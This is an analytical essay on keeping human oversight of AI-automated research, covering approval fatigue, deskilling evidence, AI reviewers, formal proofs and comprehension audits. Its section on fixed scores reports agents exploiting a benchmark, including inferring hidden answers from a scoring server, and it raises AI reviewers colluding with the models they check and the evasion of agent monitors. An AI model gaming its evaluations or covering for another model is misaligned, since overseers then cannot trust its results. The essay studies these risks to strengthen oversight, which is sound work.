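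The reviewer who approves requests without reading them saves more than three hours a day and makes a harmful mistake about once a week. If the damage shows up months later, or is never traced to the request, the reviewer doesn't learn to slow down. Each harmless request they approve unread makes reading the next one seem less worthwhile, so they can become careless without deciding to.

Mitchell and colleagues cite several descriptions of approval fatigue among users of agents, but no figure for how often people approve agents' requests. In the invented example, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of requests and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%, so the time spent on each request is more informative than the approval rate. If people start spending less time on each request but approve just as many, or spend no more time on complicated requests than on simple ones, they have probably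 stopped reading carefully.

When tired reviewers approve work too easily, they could also affect future models. Developers often train models on human feedback, and some judge agents by how often users accept their work. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next model's mistakes harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this could happen but do not show that it has.

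They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This reply seems right but incomplete. Developers are already adapting by taking shortcuts, which make the work faster without improving supervision.

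### Evidence on deskilling

When a machine does the work, people who already have a skill may lose it (deskilling), and people who are still learning may never acquire it. AI companies have reason to worry about both, but the best experiments are on learners.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 52 programmers to two groups of 26. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. One group had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a moderate to large effect (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports 17%. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically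 significant.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors in code, a skill overseers badly need. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior in its summary of the trial, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Programming experience does not seem to protect people from this effect when they are learning a new tool, and researchers at AI companies constantly have to learn new tools.

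Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who delegated all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two people had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

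The trial tested a chat assistant over a single session, with a quiz right afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people don't even have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Larger experiments on the general public found similar but smaller effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who never had it. The experiment excluded weak participants, but AI let some people who couldn't do fractions pass, which may have inflated the gap. A second experiment with 585 participants fixed this by testing people beforehand, and the gap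 shrank to 71% against 77%. It was concentrated among people who had asked for answers directly. Those who asked for hints did about as well as those without AI.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests they took without it, and the advantage lasted at least a week. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills in the process. These survey answers are self-reported, and completing a harder task with AI doesn't show that someone could check such work without it.

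The best evidence on losing an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, covering 1,443 procedures performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

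A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three phases. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

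The two studies measured slightly different things, so they can be compared only roughly. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian data for experienced doctors are compatible with no fall or with a fall of up to about 24%, so a loss as large as the Polish average looks unlikely in Norway. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they used it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

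Doctors who use this kind of AI still handle the instrument and inspect the bowel themselves. A researcher who delegates an experiment may stop designing, coding and debugging, and so lose far more practice. This is a reason to expect more deskilling in automated research, but nobody has measured it there.

Companies are unlikely to notice a loss of skill in their usual statistics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones. Two researchers may produce equally good work with agents even if only one of them could find a fault in it without help.

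People may also come to feel that the work isn't theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT felt that 45% of the code they submitted was their own, compared with 81% for students who could use only Google. Developers in *Beyond the Commit* said that knowing their own code deeply helps them fix it faster when it fails in use. An overseer who doesn't feel that the project is theirs may be slower to investigate when something looks odd.

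### Remedies and where they come from

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, most of them from other fields. The table covers five that an AI company could adopt.

| Remedy | Where the supporting work comes from | Main drawback in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Experiments with AI advice and writing assistants, and some work on agents | Makes every review longer |
| Better displays | Industrial control rooms, and some work on agents | A display can omit the error |
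| Rotation and breaks | Studies of attention and of people monitoring automated systems | A new reviewer doesn't know the project |
| Limits on workload | Airline rules on duty and rest | Hours don't measure difficulty |
| Regular work without AI | Industrial control, aviation and medicine | Costs output, and people may cheat |

Of the five measures, only friction and displays have some support from research on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite such research for requiring confirmation before a consequential step and for grouping related actions into one review. They give no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much either measure helps. The arguments for the other three measures draw on different kinds of work.

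The most promising kind of friction is to have reviewers write down what they expect before they see the agent's result. This addresses anchoring directly and leaves a record that someone can check later. The reviewer of the data filter, for example, might have predicted no change in the score and then had to explain the two-point rise. Users may resist it, since early evidence suggests that they dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Adding one minute to each of 100 daily requests would also raise the reviewer's work from three hours and 20 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore require this only for serious decisions, and has to cut routine requests to make time for it.

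Better displays save time. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and show all the related changes together, so the reviewer makes one considered decision instead of 30 hasty ones. But Bainbridge noticed that operators won't watch even an excellent display if the system almost never fails. A display that shows raw results next to the agent's summary and highlights where they differ would probably help more than a better-written summary, which could make people trust a wrong answer more.

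Breaks are easy to arrange, and the half-hour limit on attention is a good reason to have them. That limit comes from tasks in which people wait for rare signals, so it applies better to someone watching a dashboard than to someone reading code. Rotation is harder because each new reviewer has to learn the work. Bainbridge's operators needed up to half an hour to understand a plant's current state, and a reviewer might need days to understand a research project. Rotating people every few weeks, with some overlap, makes more sense than rotating them every few hours.

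Airlines limit how long a crew can work, and an AI company could similarly limit review hours. It would also need to cap the number of agents per person and hold work until it has been reviewed, because limiting hours alone would leave more work unreviewed.

Regular work without AI is the only one of the five that directly maintains skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. For a researcher, this could mean debugging one experiment a week without AI. Suppose that AI makes researchers four times as productive, as the median respondent in Anthropic's staff poll reported. Working without it for four hours of a 40-hour week would reduce their output by about 7.5%. That loss seems reasonable if it keeps overseers able to find faults themselves, although nobody has shown that four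 hours is enough.

Enforcing time without AI may be harder than paying for it. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, about a quarter used it despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment platform and checked compliance with screen recordings. Employees under deadline pressure would have a stronger reason to cheat, so a company would need to reserve the time and drop its productivity targets for those hours.

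Competitions that forbid AI suggest another approach. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers. The results are consistent with the idea that supervised qualifying rounds without AI admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. A company could similarly let researchers practise however they like and occasionally check what they can do without AI.

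Planting flawed proposals among the real ones can keep reviewers alert as well as test them. Airports similarly insert images of fake threats into baggage scans. Bainbridge warned against raising a system's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers might accept planted errors more readily if they knew about the practice in advance and were told about each error immediately after reviewing it. Monitoring how long people spend on each review could also reveal fatigue, but it is workplace surveillance. If managers use the data to judge performance, reviewers may learn to leave a page open for the expected time.

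None of these measures lets a person read ten times as much. Bainbridge argued that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. For AI research, that would mean smaller changes, simpler experiments and fewer agents per person, which would sacrifice some of the speed that led companies to automate the work.

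## When AI reviewers or formal proofs can replace human review

Slowing AI research to a pace people can follow would give up much of the speed that companies wanted from automating it. Companies can instead automate part of the review. They can have another AI system review the work, accept any work that reaches a fixed score, or require a computer-checked proof.

| Substitute | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | What a person must still decide |
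|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | Another model looked and found no serious fault | Faults the reviewer shares with the author, or can't see in what it reads | Which work it may approve alone |
| Fixed score or test suite | The work met a target on particular cases | Whether it works on other cases, and whether it reached the score honestly | What to measure, and what counts as cheating |
| Computer-checked proof | A precise statement follows from certain definitions and assumptions | Whether the statement means what people think it means | Whether it is the right statement |

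### AI reviewers

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused failures on its chatbot site. The company says the engineers who missed those bugs were among the best in the world at building such systems.

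Suppose those engineers catch 80 of every 100 bugs and miss 20. Adding an AI reviewer that catches a third of the missed bugs would reduce the misses to about 13. If the AI worked alone, the result would also depend on how many of the other 80 it caught, and Anthropic's sample contains none of those because they never caused an incident. To do as well as the engineers, the AI could miss at most seven of the 80, so it would have to catch more than 90% of them. It may well do so, but a test on past incidents can't show it. This figure also leaves out false alarms, and a reviewer that raised one on every second change would be hard to work with.

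Both the engineers and Claude would have missed the remaining two thirds of the bugs. A newer model would presumably catch some of them. Others may be nearly impossible for any reviewer to spot because the fault isn't in the change itself. For example, two changes that are harmless separately may crash the site when combined. A trial run or a gradual release is more likely than another reviewer to expose that kind of bug.

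Anthropic could compile its list of bugs because the site had visibly failed. Flawed experiments can go unnoticed, so the same test applied to research would cover only the errors that people eventually found.

An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the work. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and also reviews it. If the model is wrong about how a software library behaves, the author will write code that relies on the mistake, and the reviewer will miss it. The two may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. If the model is misaligned, one copy might deliberately overlook what another has done.

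Adding more AI reviewers helps a company less when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a fifth of 100 errors. If misses are independent, 20 errors get past one reviewer and four get past two. But if 30 of the 100 errors come from a misunderstanding that every copy of the model shares, 44 get past one reviewer (all 30, plus a fifth of the other 70) and about 33 get past two. A third reviewer would barely help. These numbers are invented, and the real overlap in research code could be much smaller or larger.

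People share blind spots too, especially within a team, but theirs probably differ from Claude's. This is a reason to keep some human reviewers even if each is worse than Claude. A model from another company should also help, but to a limited extent, because models learn from much of the same text. A different method of checking can also find what a model misses. The company category.xyz, which formally verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain, describes bugs in Monad that Claude Opus 4.8 missed.

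### Fixed scores

A score seems to avoid the problem of blind spots, because a method either reaches the target or doesn't. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which agents researched how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, is a good test of this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the setup. A small model, the teacher, judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and often got it wrong. A larger model, the student, had to learn the task from the teacher's unreliable judgements. The researchers measured success as

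performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct answers would score 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two of the researchers closed 23%, but this comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, whereas the agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel, could invent their own.

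People chose the problem and the scoring, and also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had.

The agents' best method carried over fairly well to new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues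 say it had recovered 78%. Nobody seems to have tried the best method, which had recovered 97%, at that scale. The trial therefore shows that a method with a high score on small models can fail to transfer, but not that the best method would fail.

The agents also exploited the scoring, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher.
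- On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- Agents trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept whichever scored best, and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents worked out the hidden answers from the scoring server. They changed their answer to one test question, left the rest alone, and watched whether the score went up.

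Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and that they don't invalidate the results. That seems right for the main finding, since the best method also worked on other tasks. But the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test, and some of the 97% probably reflects this. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. They recommend testing any method the agents find on entirely new data.

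One of these exploits, running code to see whether it works, would be good practice elsewhere. It counted as cheating here only because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher, and the score didn't reflect that purpose. Someone who knew the purpose had to look at how the agents had got their results. This was still manageable in April because the researchers could understand the agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. They expect this to get harder if companies reward agents only for results.

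Anthropic reported a more encouraging follow-up in August 2026. Claude looked for training methods to reduce each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Poor transfer to large models therefore looks more like a weakness of the April trial than a permanent limit.

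Humans still choose what the benchmarks measure. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A method could do very well on all ten scores and still leave a serious problem unsolved because nobody had thought to measure it.

In August, Anthropic also combined a fixed score with an AI reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in the agents' written reasoning. Having a person read a small sample would be a useful but weak check. If someone read 100 of the other roughly 1,560 transcripts at random and found no cheating, up to about 3% of those 1,560 could still contain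 it (at 95% confidence). That is about 47 transcripts, more than the AI reviewer found.

The April experiment belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues found progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using the field's protocols in production.

### Proofs in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error broke the argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from that paper. A tired expert can easily miss a sign error, which is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse.

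About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. None of the three withdrawn papers did. If anyone had tried to write the faulty argument in Lean, the checker would have rejected it. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, but a human reader is far more likely to miss a wrong step.

A checked proof does not require anyone to trust the AI that wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is an advantage over an AI reviewer, which might be persuaded by the same bad argument as the author.

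But a proof checker can only confirm the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. By this theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive". But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false.

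Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. If someone restricted the theorem to whole numbers n greater than 2 and less than 3, Lean would accept a proof at once, since there are no such numbers. A careless reader would see a checked proof of what looked like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. OpenAI's release had 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. According to Xena, OpenAI never claimed that the code did more and had only published it alongside the papers. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume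 that the code proves its main result.

The same question arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem does not establish.

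Checking that a statement matches its intended meaning can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. However, a working proof does not rule out wrong definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

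An outsider may not have the hardware even to run the checker. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the same author tried to check them and ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but worry about calls to formalize all of mathematics in Lean as fast as possible. They think that doing this badly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

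### Proofs about software

Code written for AI research is closer to ordinary software than to pure mathematics, and proofs about software have also become much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically turned these tests into precise statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. Fuzz tests can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that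 the tests had missed.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 900,000 hours, or about 450 working years, to read them. The checker verifies the proofs, so people need to read only the statement, which is much shorter. Formal proof may therefore be the only one of the three substitutes that removes most of the reading instead of handing it to another fallible reader.

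The guarantee is narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it covers 239 entry points into the libraries, running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. A real machine might differ from the model. The proofs mainly rule out crashes and memory errors, so a library for unpacking compressed files would pass even if its output were always blank, as long as it exited normally. Claude proved a stronger property for one piece of Linux's compression code, that it follows the published standard for its format. This was possible because people had already written down what the code is supposed to do.

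Most research code has no such document. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude restate some of the company's code in formal languages, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but say that this doesn't yet answer whether the code is correct. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but likewise says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing that a system has been verified does not fill him with confidence.

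The scoring server in Anthropic's April experiment shows how proving a sensible-looking statement can fail to prevent a leak. A security engineer might have asked for a proof that the server never sends out the correct answer to a test question. The server could have met that requirement because it sent only scores, but the agents would still have worked out the answers by changing one response at a time and checking the score. The right statement would have limited what anyone could infer from a series of scores, but the researchers had not foreseen the need for it.

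### Combining the checks

A company can use all three substitutes on the same piece of work. Suppose an agent writes a filter to remove duplicates from training data. The agent could prove that the filter deletes an item only if an identical copy remains. The company could train a small model on the filtered data and evaluate it with a test the agent has never seen. An AI reviewer, preferably from a different company, could read the code for anything the proof and the test leave out. A person would then read the few lines that state what the filter must do and decide whether removing duplicates is a good idea. If a text appears a thousand times because it is important, perhaps more than one copy should stay in the training data.

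That person would spend minutes on the filter instead of hours because they wouldn't have to follow the code line by line. This only works if someone can say in advance what the filter should do. Proofs therefore suit the parts of research with exact rules, such as which files an agent may open or whether it can change its own logs. Scores suit work with a measurable goal, if the agents can't see or influence the final test. AI reviewers can read any work, but there is the least independent evidence that they are right when the work has no exact rules or agreed score. It would be reasonable to let them approve routine changes alone while people check a sample, as Meta does with ordinary software, and to keep human reviewers for changes to how a model is trained.

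None of the three can settle whether to build a more capable successor. Nobody knows how to state "this model will be honest when no one is watching" in a form a computer could prove, and researchers still disagree about how to score that kind of honesty. Even a perfect check would not weaken the argument for human consent, which is about who has the right to take the risk.

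## How to test whether supervision works

A company that leaves some decisions to people needs to know whether those people understand what they approve. Asking them is easy but unreliable, because people judge their own understanding badly. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about AI in university mathematics, cites research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with how much they had understood. An overseer may likewise feel sure about an experiment just because they read a clear summary of it.

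Better evidence comes from questioning people about work they have already approved, or from tracing the mistakes that got past them.

### The comprehension audit

The most detailed plan for questioning people is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. They grade how well the team understands the work, not the work's quality. Each audit covers one contribution, which is a unit of work that a person or team is responsible for and that changes what the company builds or believes. Examples include a finished experiment, a new dataset, or a change to the training recipe. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs.

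The proposal illustrates an audit with a fictional case, which Claude drafted and the authors edited. A five-person team has a program that tries many settings for fine-tuning a model, scores the resulting models, and automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program in six weeks.

Before they audit anyone, the auditors spend about two weeks learning how the company works, much as a new researcher would. They then follow its experiments, code changes and upcoming approvals. They audit a limited number of contributions, choosing some at random and others because something looks wrong. In this case, the team's output of code had tripled while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. Everything else looked healthy, as someone had reviewed every change and the automated tests passed.

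The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the design, the code, the results and any record of why people made their decisions. They can use AI to navigate the material, but they have to understand the work well enough to discuss it themselves. An auditor who helped make or supervise the contribution must step aside. If the records show that people were closely involved, or the risk is low, the auditors can stop here and write a short report explaining why. They can't do this with contributions picked for the random sample, because skipping some of those would bias the sample.

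The team learns about the audit only then. The company proposes who will attend the meeting, and the auditors check the names against the project's history and can call in others. The meeting has to take place before the team has time to learn what it should already have known. If the company misses the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting happens.

The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or come up with answers. Anyone whose answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work has to say so.

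In the fictional case, the team's leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where in the code this happens, and a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests it never took. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and the leader doesn't know.

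The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important areas and comes with a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure. This team fails, despite its good answers about the design, because nobody present could correctly explain how the program decides which models other teams receive.

The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board may talk to both sides or order a new audit, but it should rely mainly on the original meeting, since a second meeting would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

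After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use. This team has to stop the automatic promotion of models, find out whether any unfinished run got through, fix the scoring, and show the auditors that it now understands the program. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases.

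### What the team has to understand

The audit has three tiers of required understanding.

| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show | Example from the fictional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions | Detailed answers, including why it works and how it can fail | How the program scores an unfinished run |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and reasonable diligence | Which settings did best, and any odd results |
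| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than people in the industry generally know | Why the winning settings improved the model |

The limited tier excludes explanations of what inside a model causes its behavior because nobody can reliably give them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and developers usually can't say which ones make the model flatter a user or why. If auditors demanded such explanations, every team would fail, and the results would no longer distinguish careful teams from careless ones.

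The exclusion is sensible, but it leaves out much of what people worry about. A team could explain every line of its training code and still not know why the resulting model lies. The standard also depends on the rest of the industry, so it rises if researchers get better at explaining models and could fall if every company's understanding declined at the same time.

A second fictional case shows that a team can pass with a mistake in its work. An engineer got a strange test result, ran the test again on another machine with a new random seed, and reported the normal-looking second result. The engineer could list three possible causes but didn't know which was right, and admitted to the auditors that there was no good reason to discard the first run. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer knew what was uncertain and could follow the criticism. Bodkin and colleagues want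 people to be able to admit mistakes without failing. But another auditor could reasonably have failed this team, which suggests the grades will need a lot of calibration.

At least one team member must be able to answer each question, but different people can answer different questions. If the only expert on an important system leaves, the people still building on it have about two months to recover that expert's knowledge.

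*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) has a more demanding definition of collective understanding. Members must be able to find and combine each other's expertise and examine disagreements, and the group must keep this ability as people come and go. An answer stored in a repository doesn't count unless people can connect it to what they know. In the fictional team, one person might know how the scoring works and another might know that runs often stop early, without either realising that the combination is a problem. Auditors could test for this with questions that no one can answer alone.

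How much understanding oversight requires is still an open question. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a "capability-comprehension gap", in which people's results improve with AI while their understanding of the work declines. They argue that oversight is no longer meaningful below a minimum level of understanding, which they call the cognitive integrity threshold. They propose periodically testing people without AI and having institutions intervene when people fall below the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this proposal doesn't specify how an AI company should apply the threshold or what must stop when someone fails.

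The audit fills that gap with a grading rubric, but the rubric does not determine where to set the passing threshold. Understanding probably declines gradually, so a team that just fails may catch errors about as well as one that just passes. A company still has to set a threshold if it wants a rule that can stop a project.

### How many audits a company needs

Let *f* be the share of a company's contributions that would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To make this at least *d*, the company needs

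*n* ≥ ln(1 − *d*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit and the company wants a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, the formula gives 16.01, so it needs 17 audits. If only 5% would fail, it needs 90.

The company's output doesn't appear in the formula. If agents do eight times as much research next year, reviewing all of it takes eight times as long, but 17 audits still give the same chance of finding a failure. This is a big advantage, because according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. (Each audit may take longer, however, if contributions become larger or harder to follow.)

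The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure, but they will miss some. At ten minutes per topic, a 90-minute meeting covers nine topics. If a contribution has 15 topics and the team doesn't understand one of them, auditors who choose topics at random will reach it 60% of the time. Each audit then finds a failure with probability 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, and the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 29. Good auditors choose topics better than at random, but they will also sometimes believe a wrong answer.

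| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Audits for a 99% chance if auditors recognise 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 29 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 75 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 152 |

Bodkin and colleagues expect two auditors working together to complete about two audits a week. At that pace, 17 audits fit into a quarter, but 152 would take almost a year and a half. When failures are rare, auditors therefore have to use warning signs to choose what to audit, rather than choosing at random.

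A company can draw only limited conclusions from 17 audits. If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits still have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure, so a single failure is a reason to look closer but not proof of a widespread problem. If all 17 contributions pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence), or 27% if auditors recognise only 60% of failures.

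The formula also treats the audits as independent. This is reasonable if auditors pick each contribution at random from the whole company, even if the failures are concentrated in a few teams. But it takes time to learn a team's work, so auditors will be tempted to do several audits on the same team.

Spreading audits across teams can matter more than doing a few extra. Suppose a company has 20 teams of equal output, where five teams understand none of their work and the other 15 understand all of it. A quarter of contributions would fail an audit, so 17 audits drawn at random from the whole company would very likely find a failure. If the auditors do all 17 in two randomly chosen teams, they have only a 45% chance of finding one, because both teams will understand their work 55% of the time (15/20 × 14/19). If they audit 17 different teams, they are certain to find a failure, since only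 15 teams understand their work.

The auditors' mistakes may be related too. If neither auditor knows much about reinforcement learning, they could miss every failure in that area, no matter how many audits they do. They might still find a failure in another area in twenty-nine audits. Teams also talk to each other, so once auditors have asked a few teams about unfinished runs, the next team will have looked up the answer.

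### Trials so far

No company had piloted the audit when Bodkin and colleagues proposed it, and no trial has become public since. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, came closest in the access it required. But METR interviewed employees to help estimate how much AI speeds up research, not to test whether they could explain their own projects. According to Lorica, METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. A comprehension auditor would need to see the code, since in the fictional case the code showed that the leader's answer was wrong.

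In October, METR published two other reviews of these companies' safety work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise and concludes that the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents had weaknesses as of 21 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's own account of the risks from misaligned models, using only the company's internal report from August. Neither review tested whether staff understood their projects.

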